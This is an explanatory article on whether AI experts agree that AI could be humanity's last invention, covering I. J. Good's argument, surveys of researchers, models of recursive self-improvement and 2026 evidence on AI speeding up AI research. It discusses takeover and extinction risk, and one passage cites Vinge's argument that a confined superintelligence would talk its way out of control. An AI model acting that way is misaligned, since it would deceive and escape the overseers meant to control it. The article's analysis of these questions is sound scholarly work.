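# Whether AI Experts Agree That AI Could Be Humanity's Last Invention

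## The claim and what would count as a consensus

The idea that artificial intelligence (AI) could be humanity's last invention goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that the first machine to outdo people at every intellectual activity would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Writers on AI still use the phrase, often with a darker meaning than Good's, and some add that experts agree.

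Fazl Barez, a senior research fellow at the University of Oxford who works on AI safety, made such a claim around the turn of 2026. In The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*, he said that among experts "nobody really disagrees" that AI "could potentially be the last technology humanity ever builds" if people fail to solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, and fail to make the system safe. He called the timing and likelihood of such an outcome "an open question".

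In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI could kill all humans within a decade. NDTV's *Before Jacob Coxon, Elon Musk And Other Experts Warned* called that scenario "far from consensus view". Barez and NDTV can both be right, because Coxon's claim is much stronger than the one Barez had in mind. Whether experts agree depends on which claim is at issue, who counts as an expert, and how their answers are combined.

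### Two readings of "last invention"

On the first reading, which is Good's, people no longer need to invent because machines do it better. On the second, AI causes human extinction or permanently disempowers people, so no humans remain to invent anything, or those who remain are no longer in charge.

The documentary filmmaker James Barrat popularised the second reading with his book *Our Final Invention: Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era* (2013). *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from the book, first explains the phrase in Good's hopeful sense, that machines would meet every human need and nobody would have to invent anything more. Barrat then adds the condition that most people who quote Good leave out, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". His darker title comes from that condition.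 If the machine is not docile, it may be the last invention because its inventors do not survive it.

Good thought that human survival depended on building such a machine early. Almost fifty years later, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) published a notice of the plan for a research centre at Cambridge. The notice cited Good's view, then reported that some people had begun to wonder whether accelerating technology is "the very thing that will end us".

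Current writers still move between the two meanings. The economist Roberts (2026), in *AI*, asks whether AI will replace human labour and then humanity itself, and quotes Good's sentence immediately after. The mathematician Klainerman (2026) separates the two meanings in his title, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, and doubts both. Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at Oxford, discusses only the first meaning. In the Taipei Times (2026), he accepts that AI might make discovery faster and cheaper, but calls "humanity's last invention" a "much stronger claim" because it would require people to become unnecessary even as partners or supervisors of the machines.

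A person can accept either reading without the other. Good hoped that machines would take over invention and people would live well on the results. AI could also do permanent damage without being better than people at inventing. Barez worries most about a gradual danger, in which people hand over so much of their thinking and doing to machines that they lose the ability to manage without them. So a survey that finds researchers expect machines to surpass people at all work supports the first reading but is not evidence for or against the second.

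### The outcomes people are asked about

Four terms recur in the evidence.

- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, in the definition that Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, put to researchers.
- Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions differ, and Frey's is a model that can perform any cognitive task.
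- Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms all people at essentially all cognitive tasks.
- An extinction or disempowerment estimate, informally "p(doom)", is the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

Superintelligence is the closest of these to Good's own idea. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) recounts that the philosopher Nick Bostrom took up Good's "ultraintelligent machine" in a 2014 book and renamed it "superintelligence". HLMI is broader in one respect, since "every task" includes physical work as well as thinking. Grace and colleagues also told respondents to consider whether such machines were feasible, not whether they would be adopted, so people could go on inventing things for years after HLMI arrived.

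Words such as "catastrophe" need the same care. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents a Delphi study, in which 272 experts answered the same questions over several rounds. They judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if business went on as usual. The study's examples of a catastrophic outcome are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so a market crash caused by AI could qualify even if nobody died. The finding is serious, but it doesn't measure whether experts think AI could be humanity's last invention in either sense.

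### Possible, likely and soon

"Could be" is a weak claim, because anyone who gives an outcome a probability above zero, whether one in a million or nine in ten, agrees that it could happen. Near-unanimous agreement on such a claim is therefore easy to reach and not very informative.

Barez's sentence is weaker still, because of its "if". Two hypothetical researchers might both think that an unsafe superintelligence would have a 90% chance of ending humanity, but one puts the chance that engineers leave the system unsafe at 1% and the other at 50%. Leaving aside any danger from a system that engineers have made safe, the first researcher's overall estimate is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%, and the second's is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. Both can agree with Barez's sentence even though their estimates of the danger differ by a factor of fifty.

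People often have good reason to say that something is possible, however likely or unlikely it is. When Anthropic filed to go public in 2026, it wrote that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks, and the quoted words don't give a probability.

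A claim about likelihood needs a number, or at least a comparison such as "more likely than not". Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, gave a number when he backed Coxon's warning. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reports that he put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10%. This is a much bolder statement than the one in the filing, but it is only a lower bound, so it doesn't show whether Hubinger thinks the outcome is probable. In the same article, Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, put the chance at "way above 50%", but he was estimating whether people will lose control of AI in the next few decades if the race to build superintelligent robots continues completely unfettered.

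Claims that something will happen soon are another kind of claim, and most are about when a capability will arrive. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's superintelligence laboratory, wrote in November 2026 that superintelligence is very close and that the choices of the next year will shape humanity's future, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told CBS News that today's systems are "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans. Neither statement settles how things would turn out, since a person could expect superintelligence in two years and think it will go well, or expect it in 2100 and think it will kill everyone.

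A report that "experts agree AI could be the last invention" has to specify which of these claims it means. If it doesn't, it is safest to read "could" as meaning only "possible".

### Who the experts are

The word "expert" covers people who have very different knowledge and don't share a single field of study. Besides Hubinger, Tegmark and Mitchell, that one CBS News article draws on Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads a forecasting group, and Darrell West, a technology specialist at the Brookings Institution, a think tank.

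Staff at the leading AI companies work most closely with the newest systems and may see results months before anyone outside. But they also earn their living from those systems, and the public hears mostly from the few who speak up or resign. Executives know their company's plans and finances, but their public statements also have to persuade investors, customers and regulators. Academic researchers have fewer commercial ties, but many work on areas of AI far from the largest models, and much of what they know about those models comes from what the companies choose to publish.

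Safety specialists have spent the most time on how an advanced system might go wrong. But people who already think the danger is serious are more likely to choose that career, so wide agreement among them partly reflects who joins the field. Some forecasters, called superforecasters, have a measured record of accurate predictions on short-range questions, though they usually have no special knowledge of AI. AI researchers generally lack such a record. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research, not in forecasting it, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that nobody can have a track record on AGI, since it has not happened yet. The same review warns that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about how far the field can go.

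The groups overlap. Barez is an academic and a safety specialist, and Kokotajlo has been company staff and is now a forecaster. But the choice of group can change the answer a lot. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, using a question adapted from one Grace and colleagues had asked AI researchers. The audience's median answer before the event was in the 40 to 60% band, while the researchers' median had been 5%. The most obvious cause of the gap is that people chose to attend, but part of it may come from small changes in the wording, the use of bands instead of free numbers, and the two years of AI progress between the surveys. The 10% figure in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) comes from 241 language models rather than people.

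### Three summaries of the same answers

The same group's answers to the same question can sound different depending on how they are summarised. Suppose five researchers estimate the probability of extinction or disempowerment at 0, 1, 5, 10 and 65%. These invented estimates have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, matching those that Grace and colleagues found in 2023 among 1,321 researchers.

Suppose five people give answers of 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean, which is the sum divided by the number of people, is 16.2%. A third option is to report the share of people at or above some threshold. Here, two of the five, or 40%, give at least 10%.

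One newspaper could therefore report that the typical researcher puts the risk at 5%, another that researchers put it at 16% on average, and a third that 40% of researchers see at least a 10% chance of disaster. All three reports would be accurate and based on the same five people, but a reader would probably take them for three conflicting studies.

The mean is much higher than the median because one person answered 65%. If that person had answered 15%, the mean would fall to 6.2%, while the median and the share above the threshold would stay the same. The weakness of the threshold share is that whoever reports it picks the threshold. Three in five people answered 5% or more, but only one in five answered 25% or more. The wording matters too, because one of the five answered exactly 10% and so counts under "at least 10%" but not under "more than 10%". This is a practical problem in real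 surveys, where people often give round numbers. Grace and colleagues use both wordings for the same result.

Anyone who gives a probability above zero agrees that AI "could" end or disempower humanity. Four of the five respondents did so, but only one thinks it is more likely than not, and none said when it might happen.

None of the three summaries measures agreement. If five people all answered 5%, their median would be the same as this group's, whose answers range from 0 to 65%. A consensus should require most members of a named group to give similar answers to the same question about a defined outcome. Philosophers of science add other conditions, such as that the people who agree did not simply take the view from one another.

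### What the agreement is about

Experts can agree on a conclusion, such as that AI will probably cause human extinction, or that it almost certainly will not. They can also agree that a question is open, which is a real but different finding. Grace and colleagues found a wide range of views on almost every question, and wrote that some of the biggest areas of consensus were on "how wide-open possibilities for the ...". It is technically accurate to summarize this as "experts agree that AI may end humanity", but it would be just as accurate to say "experts agree that AI may turn out extremely well".

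People can agree on what to do without agreeing on the odds. In the same survey, 70% of respondents thought that society should give AI safety research a higher priority, but they disagreed over whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. Hundreds of AI researchers and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from 2023, which Klainerman quotes in full, calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be made "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability or date, so someone who puts the risk at 1% can sign it as sincerely as someone who puts it at 50%.

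Experts can also agree on which breakthrough would matter most without agreeing that it will ever happen. Those in the CBS News article generally agree that the key breakthrough would be AI that improves itself without human help, but they differ, in some cases by decades, on when superintelligence might arrive.

Some of the evidence on what experts believe comes from surveys of published researchers, interviews, and forecasting panels. Some of these panels include people with verifiable track records. The rest of the evidence comes from views that experts volunteered in signed statements, jointly written reports, and public remarks by company leaders and employees.

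## The argument behind the claim and the objections to it

Many leading AI researchers expect AI to change the world more than any earlier technology did. Field, Douglas and Krueger trace that expectation to the idea that AI will automate AI research and so speed up its own development (*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). I. J. Good made essentially the same argument in 1965.

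### Good's argument, step by step

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only a few sentences, which break down into five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design machines better than itself.
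4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Step 1 only defines a term and doesn't show that anyone can build such a machine. Good thought that building one would take a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both, and he wrongly expected one before 2000. Few people dispute step 2. Step 3 is plausible, because if human skill was enough to produce the first machine, a more skilful designer should be able to improve on it. But if the first machine's design is already close to some limit, the more skilful designer may only arrive at much the same machine sooner.

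Most of the problems are in step 4. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but step 3 doesn't specify how much better each new machine is or how long it takes to build. Suppose the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third is 5% better than the second, the fourth is 2.5% better than the third, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote Good's sentence in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and object that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or something else slows the self-improvement loop. The lead author, Tom Cunningham, works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do.

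As Barrat noted, people who quote step 5 often leave off the proviso. The organism.earth quotations page, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, ends the sentence just before it. Frey leaves it out of his Taipei Times column, and *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) restates Good's conclusion without it. Leaving it out turns a conditional claim into a forecast. The proviso is also harder to meet than it sounds, because Good hoped the machine itself would tell us how to control it, which helps only if the machine is already honest and cooperative.

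The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge kept the proviso but disputed it. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), he wrote that a machine of the sort Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He also doubted that people could confine it. He argued that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers would sooner or later come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free. The comparison with rabbits is weaker than it looks, since rabbits did not design humans, while engineers choose how to build and train an AI system. Still, Vinge's objection shows that step 5 depends on solving a separate problem, which steps 1 to 4 do nothing to solve.

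### The feedback loop as a model

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how the loop in step 4 could run through a whole research organisation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers. The loop doesn't require a single program that rewrites its own code. Its essential feature is that each round's improvements add to the capacity for making improvements in the next.

Economists have a standard way of writing this down. Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995, in which technology improves at the rate

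dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology and L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ is the return to research effort, so at λ = 1 twice the effort gives twice the progress. The exponent β measures how much harder further gains become as technology advances. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, L^λ × A^(−β). If research labour stays constant and β is above zero, growth slows as A rises.

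Research effort (L) rises as AI improves if Good's machines do the research. Let A stand for AI capability, and suppose that L is proportional to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^λ × A^(−β), or A^(λ−β).

Growth speeds up as A rises only if λ is larger than β, meaning the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. If β = 1 and r = 1.2, the growth rate is proportional to A^0.2, so each doubling of capability multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15. The next doubling then takes 1/1.15, or about 0.87, times as long as the last. If r is 0.8 instead, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the difference builds up as follows.

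| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (a 1,024-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 20 years |

At r = 1.2, even infinitely many doublings take only about 7.7 years in total, so capability in the model becomes infinite by then. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this mathematical case. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the milder condition in which AI can keep speeding up its own progress without outside growth in human labour or computing power. No real machine can be infinitely capable, so some factor missing from the equation would have to slow growth long before capability became infinite.

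Even the bottom row of the table, a 1,024-fold gain in twenty years, would be an enormous change. That row also assumes that only AI adds to the research effort. If companies keep hiring people and buying computers, progress can speed up even when r is below 1. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) similarly argues that gains in research generally can come faster even as each takes more work than the last, because more people work in parallel and share their methods and results. Accelerating AI progress is therefore not enough to show that r is above 1.

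### Computing power, waiting time and money

The equation treats research as if it were all thinking, but much of it is waiting for experiments. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, eight for thinking and programming and two for a training run. An AI that did the thinking and programming instantly would cut the project to two weeks, a fivefold speed-up. A more intelligent AI could shorten it further only by finding a way to learn the same thing from a shorter run.

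Experiments also require computing power, and having more ideas doesn't provide more of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If each new idea needs a test of that kind, a company with a million AI researchers could have many ideas waiting for computer time. Training data may also run short, and some parts of the research may still need human judgment.

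AI may also help with only some parts of the job. If training a model involves two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI makes one of them free, the total cost halves and then stays there until AI can improve the other. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts", and while one lasts, it could look just like the start of an explosion.

Other omitted factors make an explosion more likely. Better AI earns more money, which buys more chips, which make better AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 paper by Tom Davidson and three colleagues, combines this economic loop with a technological one, in which progress in one field of research makes research in other fields more productive. They find that the two loops together can offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. So a loop in AI software that is too weak to cause an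 explosion by itself might cause one with the extra money. But the economic loop requires factories, power stations and planning permission. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues take from The Economist.

### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion was implausible because a mind works as part of a larger system, which includes a body, an environment, other people, and a culture's accumulated tools and knowledge. A brain's intelligence therefore cannot increase on its own. He argued that a person born with an exceptional brain but raised without language or schooling would not do exceptional science. Since no individual has ever designed an intelligent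 machine alone, he reasoned, a machine somewhat cleverer than an individual could not do it either.

Chollet's point about surroundings is a fair criticism of Good's definition, which compares the machine with any one person, however clever, although modern AI is the work of large organisations. But an AI researcher inside a company would have the published literature and the company's code and computers, much as its human colleagues do. It could also work alongside many copies of itself. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Davidson, a senior fellow at the nonprofit Forethought Research, describes a scenario in which a company has built an AI equal to a top human scientist and runs thousands or millions of copies of it. By comparison, he says, the top human researchers behind today's biggest innovations may number only in the "double digits". The company's resources and the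 many copies answer much of Chollet's objection, though copies of one system might share the same blind spots and would still have to share a limited supply of computers.

Another of Chollet's arguments concerns the size of r. He pointed out that science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better instruments and methods for making discoveries. But he said its progress had been roughly steady while the number of scientists and their budgets had grown exponentially. Economists have found something similar. Cunningham and colleagues report that steady growth has required ever more research effort across industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

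That record is good evidence that β is above zero, but it doesn't settle whether λ is larger, because the researchers in all those industries were people. Better AI could produce more AI researchers. The older cases lack this part of Good's loop, since a better tractor, for example, does not produce more agricultural scientists. Chollet's objection rules out the "unquestionably" in Good's argument but leaves open whether the loop is strong enough.

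Klainerman doubts that machines can have the kind of idea that later rounds of the loop would need. He accepts that some systems already improve parts of themselves. AlphaEvolve, for example, has proposed changes to algorithms used to train the language model it runs on. But AI systems learn by improving a score that people choose, and he asks what score could have led anyone to calculus, or from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. He compares the problem to making life from ordinary chemicals, where researchers can produce many of the components but cannot get them to sustain one another.

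The scientists who made those discoveries had no such score to follow either, so the question does not show that a machine can't make them. The comparison with chemistry is also imperfect. AI research is already a working process that companies can hand over from people to machines one task at a time, whereas nobody has a comparable half-artificial cell to start from. Klainerman is more convincing about the limits of the evidence so far. Improving one component under human direction does not show that a system can keep the whole process going by itself.

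### Know-how, supply chains and institutions

Frey assumes, for the sake of argument, that future AI can learn, experiment and come up with new solutions. He objects that a good idea is only one step toward a useful invention, and that the weakest step limits the whole process. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed in the cold, although its engines and software were among the best in the world. In the same way, an AI might discover a promising drug that never helps a patient, because someone still has to run the clinical trials, manufacture the drug at scale and get it approved.

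Much of what people need for this work is not written down. Delegations from Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union travelled to see Henry Ford's factories because the know-how was in shop-floor routines rather than blueprints. Companies could try to capture such knowledge with cameras and microphones, but Frey expects workers to withhold some of it and European privacy law to hinder the recording. He also thinks that people and machines will keep having different weaknesses. In 2023, seven years after a program beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go, researchers showed that an amateur could reliably defeat the best programs by steering them into unusual positions.

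Some of these objections don't address Good's claim, which is about what would happen if a machine surpassed people at every intellectual activity. A program that loses to an amateur at Go has not done that, so the Go result is a reason to doubt that a machine is ultraintelligent, not a reason to doubt what would happen if one were. Several of Frey's weak links, such as planning a clinical trial, organising a supply chain and preparing an application to a regulator, are also intellectual work, which Good's machine would by definition do better than people. The example of the visitors to Ford's factories also counts partly against Frey, because they went there to learn by watching, and a machine with cameras and robot hands might learn that way too.

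Frey's argument is stronger for obstacles that greater intelligence can't remove. A drug trial that tracks patients for five years can't be finished sooner. A regulator may insist that a person take responsibility, and workers may refuse to teach the machine that will replace them. These obstacles could delay the use of new inventions for decades, but most of them affect how quickly an invention reaches people, not who comes up with it. Good claimed that people would no longer *need* to invent, which could be true even if the machine's inventions were still waiting for approval. If "invention" means something that works reliably in the world and improves lives, as Frey uses the word, then people remain part of the process as long as inventions have to wait for approval.

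### Why faster AI research would not be enough

The feedback loop requires AI that is good at improving AI, but the last-invention claim requires AI that is good at inventing everything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capability, which feeds back into AI research, from "broad" capability, which is useful in the rest of the economy. Their condition for the loop to accelerate depends only on narrow capability. AI research could therefore speed up dramatically while progress in medicine, farming or construction hardly changed.

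They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. AI learns fastest where answers are quick and easy to check, as in programming, much of mathematics and the tuning of algorithms. A computer can check in seconds whether a program runs faster, but finding out whether a new school curriculum works takes much longer. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. This is consistent with AI lacking broad capability, but slow adoption could explain it equally well.

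Progress in a narrow area could still improve a system's abilities elsewhere. A system aimed only at raising benchmark scores might discover a way of learning from very few examples, which would help it in almost any field. But this is an additional step in the argument, which someone who accepts the feedback loop can consistently reject.

Neither kind of acceleration directly implies the second reading, in which AI ends or disempowers humanity. Cunningham and colleagues do think a sudden acceleration would make badly aligned AI more dangerous, because people would have less time to put safeguards in place. The value of r doesn't determine whether the safeguards would fail, which is a question about alignment.

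### The evidence from 2026

Most published figures on how much AI contributes to AI research come from AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues collect several, along with a METR survey of technical workers outside any one company.

| Measurement | Result | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| How much Anthropic's technical staff think its AI model, Claude, speeds up their work | About 4 times | Self-reported by staff in a company survey (April 2026) |
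| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Up about 8 times | Self-reported by Anthropic |
| How often Claude beats human researchers at making research decisions | 64% in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025 | Self-reported by Anthropic |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing that goes to running AI for internal coding | Up 100-fold in six months | Self-reported by OpenAI (July 2026) |
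| How much technical workers think AI raises their productivity | 1.4 to 2 times | Self-reported by workers in a METR survey (May 2026) |

All five point the same way, but none measures how much faster research advances. More lines of code may mean more progress or just longer programs. OpenAI's figure measures inputs, not results, and a 100-fold rise is easier from a small base. People can also misjudge how much AI speeds them up, and a 2025 study found that it made experienced software developers less productive.

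Cunningham and colleagues use some of these numbers for a rough test of the loop. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. They assume that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so the same result needs a third of the computing power, and that research inputs also grow about threefold. This makes r about 1, which puts the simple model above at the boundary between speeding up and slowing down. But that model assumes that research effort rises in step with A. In the fuller version, better algorithms must raise the index, and a higher index must then raise research effort. Based on how strongly the index has responded to computing power in the past, they calculate that the loop sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%.

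To see how close that is, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025 there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineers, and by 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold speed-up. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is roughly 4. Reaching the threshold of 15% a point would have taken a gain of more than ninefold, so they conclude that the loop was probably not yet sustaining itself. They add that the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the true gain per point even lower.

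The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. The same paper lists another estimate of algorithmic progress, tenfold a year instead of threefold. Changing only that input raises r to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% figure. But OpenAI's 100-fold rise suggests that research inputs have lately grown faster than threefold, which would push the threshold back up. The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became steadily more useful to researchers, so the latest figure may be higher. The authors say they cannot rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

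In November 2026, METR published a report on the pace of progress at Anthropic, where four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the researchers concluded that AI development there was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, and that most of the increase came from AI. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research.

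This is the closest thing to an outside measurement, but outsiders can't check much of it. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which McCandlish said was proprietary and could have helped competitors. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent a further speed-up. That finding bears directly on what the simple model omits, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. The estimate also relies partly on models the company hasn't released. Mowshowitz concedes that, with public models alone, someone could argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump.

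The doubling doesn't necessarily contradict the September calculation. If an AI tool made every researcher twice as fast but never improved, progress would continue at twice its old speed without an explosion. An explosion requires the tool's improvements to keep adding to the speed-up by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the work. A narrow acceleration would also show up first on tests like METR's.

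According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published self-reported figures that month on how the perplexity of its models in pretraining, a measure of how well they predict text, has improved over time. It invited other companies to do the same. Unlike the coding figures, these measure results, but they don't show how much of the improvement was due to AI, and better prediction of text is not the same as better research. The personal blog therandomarchivist reports in *2027* that OpenAI also classified its Astra 6.2 model as having "High" capability for AI self-improvement, which is also the company's own rating.

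METR's report immediately affected forecasts. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, had already brought some of its dates forward during the year. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed little except the method, adding an extrapolation of how much AI speeds up software engineers.

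*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) made a much larger change on 10 November, five days after METR's report. The milestone this time was a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that this would happen before 2029. Now all the forecasters in the group thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress.

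The update is based mainly on METR's finding, so it is not independent confirmation. The authors repeat METR's uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace and its guess that AI accounts for "perhaps" 80% of the acceleration. They also warn that they worked quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main result. Mowshowitz broadly shares their alarm but disagrees about the odds. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

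*When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found no consensus on whether progress is more likely to accelerate or level off. Some observers see AI's growing role in research as the beginning of Good's loop, while others see a useful tool, comparable to the spreadsheets that replaced paper. The report warned that new data might not resolve the disagreement because the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works. If the pace of progress doubled, a researcher who thinks experiments are the main constraint could take it as the last of the easy gains, while one who thinks ideas are the constraint could take it as the first sign of an explosion.

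## The AI Impacts surveys of published AI researchers

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled a mixed group of AI specialists about both readings of "last invention". They received replies from 170 of the 549 people they invited (31%) and published the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Müller and Bostrom defined this as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a lower bar than in later surveys. Respondents expected superintelligence to follow in less than 30 years and put the chance that it would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity at about one in three, though "bad" covers many outcomes far milder than extinction.

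AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has since asked many more people similar questions. Most headlines about what "AI researchers think" come from its surveys.

### Who took part and how their answers became dates

The series has had four rounds. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. AI Impacts collected the 2024 answers that December but did not publish them until September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

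AI Impacts invites people who have recently published peer-reviewed research at leading AI venues. In 2022 it drew them from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and it kept all six venues for 2024. Almost all the questions in the 2023 round also appeared in 2016 and 2022 (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023), so the rounds are fairly easy to compare.

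To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gives most questions to only a random part of the sample. It also words some questions in two or three ways and randomly assigns respondents to a version. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a large difference in their answers is probably due to the wording. Grace and colleagues could therefore measure these framing effects, which most pollsters can only guess at.

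For each milestone, respondents gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them named the years by which they would put the chance at 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that the milestone would arrive within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. Grace and colleagues turned these answers into a single date as follows:

1. They fitted a smooth curve, of a type called a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. The curve gives that person's probability that the milestone will have arrived by any given year.
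2. For each year, they averaged the probabilities from everyone's curves.
3. They reported the year in which the average reached 50%.

Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 10%, 50% and 90%. The average is 50%, so the aggregate date is 2047, even though the three disagree widely. The curves also can't represent the view that HLMI might never be possible, because every gamma distribution eventually approaches 100%.

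The margin of error around the average was narrower in 2023 than in 2022. Grace and colleagues point out that this came from the larger sample, and that respondents' individual predictions had not moved closer together.

### When machines could do everything people do

AI Impacts asks about the arrival of human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents estimate when HLMI will be feasible, which requires machines to surpass people at every *task*. Others estimate when full automation of labor (FAOL) will be feasible, meaning that people could build machines to carry out any *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives the year in which the average probability reached 50%.

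| Survey | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

(Portfolio gives 2059 instead of 2060 for HLMI in the 2022 round.)

The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT during that time. Portfolio notes that the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 18 in the 2024 one. Eight years of that 27-year drop are the time between the two surveys, so the researchers moved their forecast date 19 years earlier.

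Some forecasts moved later. Grace and colleagues also asked about narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a good high school history essay. Of the 18 tasks included since 2016, respondents in the later rounds expected 15 to take longer than the 2016 respondents had expected.

The strangest result in the series is that respondents have placed FAOL between 56 and 104 years after HLMI. A job is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see what job would be left. FAOL should therefore arrive at about the same time as HLMI, or even before it.

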